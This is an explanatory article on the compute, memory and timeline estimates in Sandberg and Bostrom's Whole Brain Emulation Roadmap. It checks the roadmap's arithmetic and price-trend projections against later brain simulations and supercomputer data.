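# Compute, storage and timeline estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

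## What did the roadmap set out to estimate?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer. If the model reproduced the brain's causal workings closely enough, it would behave as that brain would. People often call the idea "uploading". The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the name "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014).

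In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to estimate how soon a computer could emulate a brain. They divided the problem into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Computer hardware looked comparatively easy to forecast, since the mass market pays for faster machines regardless of interest in brain emulation. Only a small number of researchers worked on handling and scanning whole brains, and no such market supported them. The roadmap's estimates of memory, processing power and the date the hardware would become affordable all concern running the model.

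The report grew out of a workshop that the institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The organisers described emulation in their public notice, the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), as a formidable problem, but one with a well-defined goal that might be reached by extrapolating from existing technology. They invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. To produce the report, Sandberg and Bostrom combined a white paper that had circulated among the participants with what the participants contributed before, during and after the meeting. The workshop left ethics, personal identity and economic consequences for another occasion.

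### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that imitates the inner workings of another program or machine. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a model that matches the internal causal steps producing a system's outward results, at some chosen level of description, whereas a simulation need only match the results.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rule F, simulates the first if their outputs stay within some tolerance of each other, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

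Brains probably fail the strict version of this test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state eventually grows until the copy and the original diverge. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than that noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original brain might have, but its behavior wouldn't necessarily match what the original would actually have done.

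Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, kept the distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrated it with a more current example. A language model that has learned from someone's diary can reproduce that person's style and opinions, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

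Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible levels of success, from a parts list of the brain up to a model that counts as a continuation of the original person. They set aside the highest levels, which involve consciousness, personal identity and the ability to fill a human social role. The most demanding target they examined was an "individual brain emulation", whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and which keeps most of the original's memories and skills. The hardware estimates are for that target and don't address whether the machine would be conscious.

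### The eleven levels

Understanding the levels requires a few terms. A neuron is a nerve cell, which receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a fibre called the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. To represent a neuron's shape, modellers divide it into compartments, small sections that they treat as having one voltage each. A state variable is a number that the model stores and updates, such as a compartment's voltage or the concentration of a chemical. A time step is the simulated time between two updates.

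A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures how many arithmetic operations a computer does each second on numbers with fractional parts. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A model runs in real time if the computer takes one second to simulate one second of brain activity.

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a hierarchy of models that John Fiala brought to the workshop into eleven emulation levels. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before and adds finer detail, so a more detailed, "low-level" model has a higher number.

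| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI, with no neurons |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, and the wiring between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
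| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's inner geometry |
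| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A typical level 4 model uses an integrate-and-fire scheme, in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals and spikes when the total crosses a threshold. The model tracks which neuron connects to which, how strong each synapse is, and how recent activity has temporarily changed that strength. Most such models leave out the neuron's shape. This omission may matter, because signals interact within the dendrites, and Sandberg and Bostrom cited evidence that parts of a single neuron can act as small networks.

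Level 5 restores the neuron's shape by dividing each neuron into compartments. The model calculates the voltage in each compartment from the flow of ions through channels in the cell membrane, building on equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Spikes result from these ion flows, whereas a level 4 model uses a preset threshold. A level 5 model has far more values to update and must update them more often. Capturing the timing of spikes probably takes a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, whereas ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds.

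Level 6 adds chemistry. The model stores the concentrations, in every compartment, of neurotransmitters, which carry signals between neurons, and of the metabolome, the full set of small molecules in an organism. This detail may matter because neuromodulators, substances that alter how neurons respond, affect mood, learning and perception, and researchers had already identified about 200 chemical species involved in changing the strength of synapses. Much of this chemistry may be redundant, however, with many parallel reactions carrying out a few core functions. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a few state variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe, but they left open whether a model would need the full chemical cascade.

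The levels also leave some things out. Sandberg and Bostrom listed thirteen possible complications and informally rated how likely each was. They thought an emulation would very likely have to include undiscovered neurotransmitters and ion channels, but expected these to resemble the known ones and cause little trouble. They rated glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, as a "possible" requirement, though modelling glia in the same way as neurons would raise the storage demand at least tenfold. They thought it very unlikely that the brain uses quantum computation, which would have undermined the whole exercise.

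### Scale separation

A hardware estimate needs a reason to stop at one level of detail and ignore everything finer. The roadmap assumes that the brain has scale separation, which means that its large, slow behaviour does not depend on the details of what happens at much smaller or faster scales. *Separation of scales*, an explainer from the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), gives the example of the Earth's orbit, which astronomers can predict while treating the whole planet as a single point. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that Koene founded, later ran a workshop on this part of the roadmap. Its announcement, *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5*, compares the problem to emulating a Nintendo console on a PC. The emulator has to reproduce the console's operations on bits and its inputs and outputs, but it can ignore the original circuits and the quality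 of their silicon.

In a turbulent fluid, large and small scales interact so closely that nobody can predict the large swirls without also simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like this at every scale. They noted that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances do sometimes affect behaviour. That finding has little bearing on whether molecules must be simulated, but it is a difficulty for levels 1 to 3, which contain no individual neurons.

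Sandberg and Bostrom saw several places where a cut-off might lie. At the synapse, a simplified model of the effects on signals and synaptic strength might replace the detailed chemistry. At a finer scale, a model might track chemical concentrations instead of individual molecules. They thought a cut-off at the level of cortical minicolumns, vertical groups of about 100 neurons, was less likely. They considered a cut-off at the atomic scale likely, but simulating a brain at that scale would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

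The amount of hardware an emulation needs depends on where the cut-off lies. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explained that a model finer than the cut-off gains no fidelity, that a coarser one lacks functions that matter, and that nobody yet knows what resolution the brain requires. Even within the range the roadmap favoured, its processing estimate for level 6 is ten million times its estimate for level 4, a difference that an error in the neuron count could hardly match.

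Emulating the brain at a deeper level reduces how much programmers need to understand about the mind. At level 1, they would need a theory of what each part of the mind computes, which neuroscience does not have. Near the bottom of the table, they would need mostly well-understood mechanics and an enormous quantity of simple data about which molecules are where. For Sandberg and Bostrom, this was much of the appeal of emulation. Given a complete database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its parts change, engineers could in principle run the brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that in practice researchers would need some understanding of function to know which data to collect and to test whether the result worked.

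### The workshop poll

No experiment had established the cut-off, so the choice of level rested on opinion. In an informal poll of workshop participants, the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about more abstract models. Two others suggested that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought an emulation needed at least level 4 to capture what makes one brain different from another, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and noisy synapses contribute to the computation. Other participants thought that capturing individual differences required at least level 5.

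The poll is thin support for a choice that changes the estimate by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom thanked thirteen participants by name, among them the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord, but did not report how many people answered or how the question was worded. The institute had invited the participants to discuss how emulation might become feasible, and they were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Sandberg and Bostrom still used the poll to focus the roadmap on levels 4 to 6, and in 2014 Sandberg centred a random draw over levels on the workshop consensus.

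Koene, who took part in the workshop, was less enthusiastic about the report when Muehlhauser interviewed him seven years later. He said that those involved largely agreed it was not really a roadmap, since it contained no concrete plan for achieving an emulation. In his view it neglected system identification, which means inferring what a component does from its input and output signals. Asked whether he accepted scale separation, he answered "Yes-ish". His hunch was that an emulation would mix levels, working with spike timing in many places and modeling finer detail where local dynamics made it necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom had also allowed for such mixtures, but their tables estimate requirements for the whole brain at one uniform level, so those of a mixed emulation would fall somewhere between their rows.

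A much larger and more formal survey has not narrowed the range. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of long-term memory. Of these, 70.5% agreed that it consists mainly of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details, which is consistent with level 4 or 5. But there was no clear consensus on which features would have to be measured to read a memory from a preserved brain. The only features a majority considered unnecessary were those at the atomic scale or finer, and a majority thought the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules would be needed.

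The survey covered only memory, and just 7% to 12% of the people contacted responded. Its question about measurement also differs from the one the roadmap needed to answer. A scanner might have to detect a protein to determine a synapse's strength, but the running model could then use that strength without representing the protein. Koene similarly expected data collection to capture finer detail than the emulation itself in some cases. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the biological detail required for a faithful emulation as a central unresolved question.

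### From a level to a date

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom counted the entities that the model must track, whether neurons, synapses, compartments or molecules. They multiplied that count by the bytes each entity needs to estimate memory, and by the operations per update and the number of time steps per second to estimate processing power in FLOPS. Then they extended past trends in computer prices to find the first year in which a fixed budget, $1 million in the main tables, would buy that much hardware. The result is an earliest date for the computer alone, and scanning or neuroscience could easily take longer. They called the report a first draft and its estimates of entities and storage "quite debatable", but argued that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold increase in complexity would delay the date by only about five years. By the same reasoning, choosing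 the wrong level of detail could shift the date by decades.

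## How were the memory and processing figures worked out?

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated both figures by multiplying the number of items in a model by what each item needs, measured in bytes for memory and operations per second for processing. Nearly all the inputs are round powers of ten (10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by 15 zeros), so a reader can repeat most of the calculations by adding exponents. The table gives the inputs and the published results for levels 3 to 10. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes.

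| Level | Items | Bytes per item | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per update | Updates per second | Processing (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹³ connections | 5 | 50 | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ connections | 8 | 8,000 | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10 state variables | 1 | 10,000 | 10³ per compartment | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 10² metabolites | 1 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
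| 7 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 10³ proteins and metabolites | 1 | 10⁷ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 10³ proteins × 10 states | 1 | 10⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | 10¹⁶ compartments × 10³ proteins and metabolites × 10² locations | 1 | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

Redoing the arithmetic gives all the published memory figures. It also gives the published processing figures, except at levels 4 and 5, which are two of the three levels the workshop participants favoured.

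### Level 4

Level 4 of the roadmap has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, or about 10,000 synapses per neuron. Each connection takes eight bytes, four to record where it leads and four for state variables such as its strength, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. Four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion neurons, so a full address would need a fifth byte, which would add 1,000 terabytes. The synapse count affects the total more, since Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the human brain and the roadmap uses the top of that range.

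For processing, each connection takes 10 operations per update and the model updates it 1,000 times a second:

10¹⁵ connections × 10 operations × 10³ updates = 10¹⁹ FLOPS

The published figure is 10¹⁸. It would be right if each update took one operation or if the brain had 10¹⁴ synapses, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not explain the difference.

### Level 5

The 10¹⁵ compartments at level 5 come from dividing each of the 10¹¹ neurons into 10,000 pieces. Modellers usually make compartments short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbouring ones. In an unbranched fibre the pieces can be 100 to 200 micrometres long, but dendrites branch so often that they need pieces of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore used the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments.

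The level 5 memory figure of 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes, is based on ten state variables per compartment at one byte each. This is a low allowance, because a byte can represent only 256 values and the figure includes no space for addresses, which take up half the memory at level 4. Zanichelli and colleagues assumed four bytes per state variable in their own estimates, which would raise the level 5 figure to 40,000 terabytes.

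The processing sum contains a confusion of units. Sandberg and Bostrom entered the cost of a compartment as 10³ operations per millisecond. There are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so the total should be:

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10³ milliseconds = 10²¹ FLOPS

Sandberg and Bostrom instead multiplied by 10⁴ updates per second, as if 1,000 operations were needed for each 0.1-millisecond update, and got 10²² operations per second.

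The operation count almost certainly comes from Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004), which the roadmap cites for the number of operations that eleven neuron models require. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the basis of level 5, requires the most. Izhikevich counted 120 operations for each 0.1 millisecond of simulated time, or 1,200 per millisecond. At that rate, 10¹⁵ compartments need 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, about an eighth of the published figure.

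Neither error is large compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but one makes its figure too high and the other too low. In the published figures, level 5 needs 10,000 times the processing power of level 4, but correcting both errors reduces this to about 120 times.

The next step, from level 5 to level 6, multiplies the requirement by another 1,000. A factor of 10 comes from raising the number of compartments to 10¹⁶, an increase Sandberg and Bostrom did not explain. The remaining factor of 100 comes from allotting 1,000 operations to each of the 100 metabolites in a compartment, when level 5 allotted 1,000 to the whole compartment. The model also updates every chemical 10,000 times a second. The roadmap notes that gene expression takes minutes to hours and would not need such short time steps, but the level 7 figure doesn't account for this. A well-designed program could probably run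 levels 6 to 8 with considerably less computation.

### Assumptions behind the totals

All the processing figures are for a computer that updates every item at every time step, but most synapses are idle most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at rest. At one spike a second, a synapse receives a spike in only one of level 4's 1,000 time steps each second. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 10¹⁵ arrivals a second and ten operations for each, the synapses would need 10¹⁶ FLOPS, a thousandth of the 10¹⁹ above.

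Sandberg and Bostrom considered event-driven programs and concluded that they would be about as fast as ordinary ones in densely connected networks. But in the formula they used for that comparison, a synapse requires computation only when a spike reaches it, in both kinds of program, whereas in their table it requires ten operations at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven methods to reduce computation by a few orders of magnitude. They add that the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at high rates, and that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their voltages change continuously.

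Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed no improvement in algorithms, which they described as conservative. Izhikevich's simplified neuron model, published in 2003, can produce the firing patterns of all known types of cortical neuron with 13 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Such simplifications could cut the level 5 processing requirement about a hundredfold if the biophysics they leave out does not affect the network, for instance through the exact timing of spikes.

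The Roadmap also assumes that the emulation runs in real time. An emulation running at a tenth of that speed needs a tenth of the FLOPS but the same amount of memory.

The totals leave out the simulated body and its environment, as well as communication between processors. Sandberg and Bostrom put the body at around 10¹⁴ FLOPS and a convincing environment for all the senses at several times that. Together these come to less than a thousandth of the published level 4 figure, so leaving them out is reasonable, although they would add a lot at level 3. Leaving out communication is more serious. A neuron simulated on one processor sends spikes to thousands of neurons on others, and the roadmap calls this traffic a major bottleneck, but the tables count only arithmetic.

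### The unattributed estimate in the appendix

In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of the brain's capacity from other writers. The last row has no author. It describes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, all running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which is essentially level 5. Each compartment has 4 changing variables and 10 fixed parameters, at one byte apiece. The memory sum is short:

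10¹⁵ compartments × 14 bytes × 8 bits = 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits

This is 14,000 terabytes, close to the 10,000 in the main table. The published figure, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, is too large by a factor of exactly 10¹¹, which is the number of neurons, so that number was probably multiplied in twice. The published figure is also more than four times the memory that level 10 needs to record the position and velocity of every molecule in the brain.

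Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the error in 2025, giving 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits as the top of the roadmap's storage range, next to a processing range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS. That processing range corresponds to levels 3 to 9, for which the roadmap's main table gives between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 8 × 10²¹ bits.

The processing figure in the appendix row, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, is wrong too. It multiplies 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,200 operations, but 1,200 is Izhikevich's count of the operations needed to simulate one millisecond. The figure for a full second should be 1,000 times higher, or 1.2 × 10²¹. The roadmap gives two processing estimates for much the same model, 10²² in the main table and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in the appendix. Correcting the units brings both to about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS.

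### Later operation counts

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed to run a brain model with either of two kinds of neuron. The simple kind is an integrate-and-fire neuron with no spatial structure, which takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The moderately detailed kind has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. For the mouse, they estimated that a whole neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory.

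The corrected level 5 figure is 12 billion operations a second per neuron, thousands of times more. Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of compartments. At Izhikevich's rate, five compartments need 6 million operations a second and 10,000 need 12 billion. The level 5 requirement therefore depends heavily on how finely a modeller has to divide a neuron. This is unsettled, but 10,000 compartments looks generous given the available evidence. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers think two to five compartments are enough in many situations, but highly detailed models could need hundreds. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a review which found that models with few compartments can perform most of the computations known to be biologically important, with some kinds of dendritic processing as a possible exception.

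### Large simulations as a test

Supercomputer simulations allow a rougher but more practical check. The computing capacity used per synapse is the machine's rated speed multiplied by the number of seconds it took to simulate one second, divided by the number of synapses. The inputs for level 4 allow 10⁴ operations per synapse per simulated second, and those for level 5 allow 1.2 × 10⁶ per compartment as corrected, or 10⁷ as published.

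The necessary numbers are available for three simulations. In 2006 Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated a patch of cortex with 22 million neurons of six compartments each, at the time the largest network of full Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) modelled a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on Japan's K computer. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues reported a model of the whole human brain with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, estimated that the GPU simulation used roughly a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second.

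| Simulation | Synapses | Rated speed (FLOPS) | Times slower than real time | Capacity per synapse per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djurfeldt and colleagues | 11 billion | 1.15 × 10¹³ | 5,942 | 6.2 × 10⁶ |
| Yamazaki and colleagues | 5.4 trillion | 1.13 × 10¹⁶ | 578 | 1.2 × 10⁶ |
| Lu and colleagues | 47.8 trillion | about 10¹⁷ | 65 to 119 | 1.4 to 2.5 × 10⁵ |

The 2006 run fits level 5 quite well, at about five times the corrected figure and somewhat below the published one. The two runs with simple neurons used about 120 times the level 4 figure for the cerebellum and 14 to 25 times for the whole brain. Rated speed overstates the arithmetic a machine performs, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. But a real simulation involves that waiting, and the roadmap did not account for it. Wang and Aimone made the same point about large models in general, writing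 that updating the neurons is straightforward but that the communication synapses require soon becomes much more demanding. Lu and colleagues got as far as they did partly by routing messages between groups of GPUs through designated "bridge" processors, which reduced congestion.

At the rate Lu and colleagues achieved, a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses would need a machine rated at 1.4 to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS to run in real time, more than a hundred times the published level 4 figure. Wang and Aimone concluded that the largest machines of 2024 were in the right range for modelling every synapse in the brain, but by this calculation the model would run at least about a hundred times slower than real time. Wang and Aimone also expected learning, dendrites and randomly behaving synapses to increase the computing power needed, possibly far beyond what conventional supercomputers could provide.

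The level 4 memory estimate was more accurate. With 16 gigabytes on each GPU, Lu and colleagues had about 224 terabytes of GPU memory for 47.8 trillion synapses, or under five bytes per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom had allowed eight.

A more detailed simulation followed in November 2025. Writing for the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, Dueweke (2025) announced a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 brain regions. Each neuron had a branching shape divided into many compartments, and the program calculated the ion flows and voltages in each, so this was a level 5 model. Scaling the published level 5 figure by the number of synapses gives the speed it would need for real time:

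10²² FLOPS × (2.6 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵) = 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS

Dueweke put Fugaku's speed at more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. To run as fast as a living mouse's brain, the model would need up to about two-thirds of the machine by the published figure, or about 8% by the corrected one. The announcement doesn't give the model's running speed or the share of Fugaku it used, so it can't be used to tell which prediction is closer. It does confirm that a machine of roughly the predicted size can run such a model at some speed.

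### Why a brain-sized model may not be an emulation

A model with the wrong connections takes as much computing power to run as one with the right connections. In the simulations of Sandberg and Bostrom's day, programmers set the differences between neurons at random, but the two saw no reason why a faithful model of the same structure should need more storage. Large simulations are therefore a fair test of the hardware estimates, but weak evidence of successful emulation.

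A simulation had already matched the human brain in size before the roadmap appeared. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, the numbers the roadmap uses for a whole human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. Each simulated second took 50 days. To save memory, the program regenerated each connection whenever it needed it, so it could not store what a particular brain had learned.

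Lu and colleagues had much better data, but no map of anyone's synapses. They used brain scans to estimate the density of neurons in blocks three millimetres across, and the probability that neurons in one block connect to those in another. They then adjusted the model to fit functional MRI recordings, which track blood oxygen averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The fit was good, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but many different wirings could produce the same averages. The model's neurons were also of a simple, uniform type, and Izhikevich had advised using plain integrate-and-fire models only for mathematical analysis, because they cannot reproduce some of the most basic behaviour of cortical neurons.

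The mouse model had realistic neurons, but its wiring came from general databases of cell types and connections. Nobody had mapped a mouse's whole cortex synapse by synapse. The largest piece that researchers had densely reconstructed by 2025 was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The same report's requirements for even a candidate emulation include a complete and verified map of connections, a realistic variety of cell types, neurons with compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and synapses that can grow and disappear. No simulation rated by Zanichelli and colleagues scored highly on every dimension. Their two scenarios for estimating hardware also leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built to either specification could not form new memories.

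More computing power would not supply the missing information. According to the report's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that human emulation was still a few decades away and that, even with vastly more computing power, researchers might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

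## How did the figures become dates, and how have the dates held up?

Sandberg and Bostrom projected the fall in processing costs at two rates, a slower one based on ordinary computers and a faster one based on supercomputers. Since 2008, processing has become cheaper at close to the slower rate. Memory has become cheaper much more slowly than they projected.

### The price trends

Most of the data came from John McCallum, a computer science professor who collected decades of prices for processors, memory and disks. Sandberg and Bostrom converted the prices to 2007 dollars and fitted exponential curves, assuming that hardware improves by the same percentage every year. They described each curve by its "decade time", the number of years a tenfold improvement takes. For working memory per dollar, the decade time was 4.8 years.

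Processing was less direct. McCallum's data mostly measured MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and MIPS per dollar had a decade time of 5.6 years. An emulation needs FLOPS, which had grown a little more slowly. In machines with both measurements, FLOPS rose roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89. The roadmap's formula for ordinary computers uses 0.88, with t as the year:

millions of FLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

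Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives a decade time of about 6.4 years for the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom also had some direct measurements of FLOPS per dollar from LINPACK, a standard test that times a computer solving large systems of equations. These gave a longer decade time of 7.7 years, but they were noisier, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not use that figure for the dates.

For supercomputers they turned to the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 fastest machines on LINPACK. Between 1993 and 2008, performance on the list rose tenfold every 3.7 years. The list has no prices, so they calibrated the trend with one machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which reached 1.026 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOPS) and cost about $100 million:

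millions of FLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

This formula treats growth in speed as if it were growth in speed per dollar. Supercomputers were getting faster partly because each new one had more processors, as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, and more processors cost more money. They also cited the economist William Nordhaus's finding that supercomputers seemed to lag behind ordinary computers in performance per dollar.

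### From a formula to a year

The published requirement for level 4 is 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10¹² million FLOPS. On a budget of $1 million, each dollar has to buy 10⁶ million FLOPS. Solving the commodity formula for the year gives:

t = 2007 + (5.6 ÷ 0.88) × log₁₀(10⁶ ÷ 2.33) = 2007 + 6.36 × 5.63 = 2042.8

The roadmap prints 2042, apparently dropping the fraction. The same calculation gives the printed commodity dates for levels 5 and 6 but not the printed supercomputer dates, so the last column of this table shows recalculated supercomputer dates.

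| Level | Memory, $1 million | Commodity trend, $1 million | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Supercomputer trend, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The roadmap labels its supercomputer column "$1 million", but the formula produces those dates only for a budget of $100 million, the price of Roadrunner. The level 3 entry points to the same mistake, since it gives 2008 as the year when $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOPS and its footnote cites Roadrunner. Every date in the column is therefore 7.4 years too early for a budget of $1 million.

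The mistake also affects the advice for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which is the adjustment for a thousandfold larger budget at 3.7 years per factor of ten. For level 4 that gives about 2008, when $1 billion would have bought only about 10¹⁶ FLOPS at Roadrunner's price, a hundredth of the requirement. The printed dates already assume $100 million, so the budget is only ten times larger and the right subtraction is 3.7 years. The project would then reach level 4 in 2015, level 5 in 2030 and level 6 in 2041.

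Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. This still holds after the correction on the supercomputer trend, where $1 million buys the hardware in 2041. On the commodity trend, $1 million doesn't buy it until 2068, and even $1 billion only brings the date forward to 2049.

### The cost of a tenfold error

The roadmap's rule that a tenfold error shifts a date by about five years is a fair average of the times it gives for tenfold growth. By that rule, the arithmetic errors at levels 4 and 5 have fairly little effect on the dates. Correcting level 5 to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, for example, moves the recalculated supercomputer date from 2041 to 2037.

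But the larger uncertainties span many factors of ten. The processing required at levels 4 and 6 differs by seven orders of magnitude, which amounts to 45 years on the commodity trend and about 26 on the supercomputer trend. The choice of trend matters about as much. At level 5, the printed dates for the two trends are 35 years apart, or 27 after correcting the budget.

Small differences in the decade time also add up over a long projection. Sandberg and Bostrom's commodity formula uses a decade time of 5.6 years, but they gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years, which puts the level 5 date anywhere from 2045 to 2102.

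### Processing power since 2008

In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 to pass 10¹⁸ FLOPS. This was three years after the printed date for level 4, but machines of this class cost far more than $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost at $600 million and give the speed of El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, as 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. At the typical cost, a buyer would get about 2,900 million FLOPS per dollar. For 2025, the supercomputer formula predicts about 400,000 million FLOPS per dollar and the commodity formula about 1,600 million.

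The supercomputer trend was therefore too optimistic by a factor of more than 100, while the commodity trend was within a factor of two. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, performance per dollar took about 6.7 years to grow tenfold, or 6.3 after adjusting for inflation. If that pace continues, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in the early 2040s, about when the commodity trend predicted. This estimate rests on two machines and one approximate price, but the bottom of the TOP500 shows a similar slowdown.

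Sandberg and Bostrom had a separate formula for the 500th-ranked machine, because they thought a brain emulation project could easily get access to one that powerful. The formula starts from about 9 trillion FLOPS in 2008 and grows tenfold every 3.92 years. (The roadmap gives the result in FLOPS, but the numbers only make sense in millions of FLOPS.) It predicts about 600 petaFLOPS for November 2026. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the list, gives the actual figure as 2.857 petaFLOPS. The prediction is about 200 times too high, and would have put the 500th machine ahead of the one that ranked 12th. Since 2008, tenfold growth has taken about 7.4 years, close to the 7.7 that LINPACK results had suggested.

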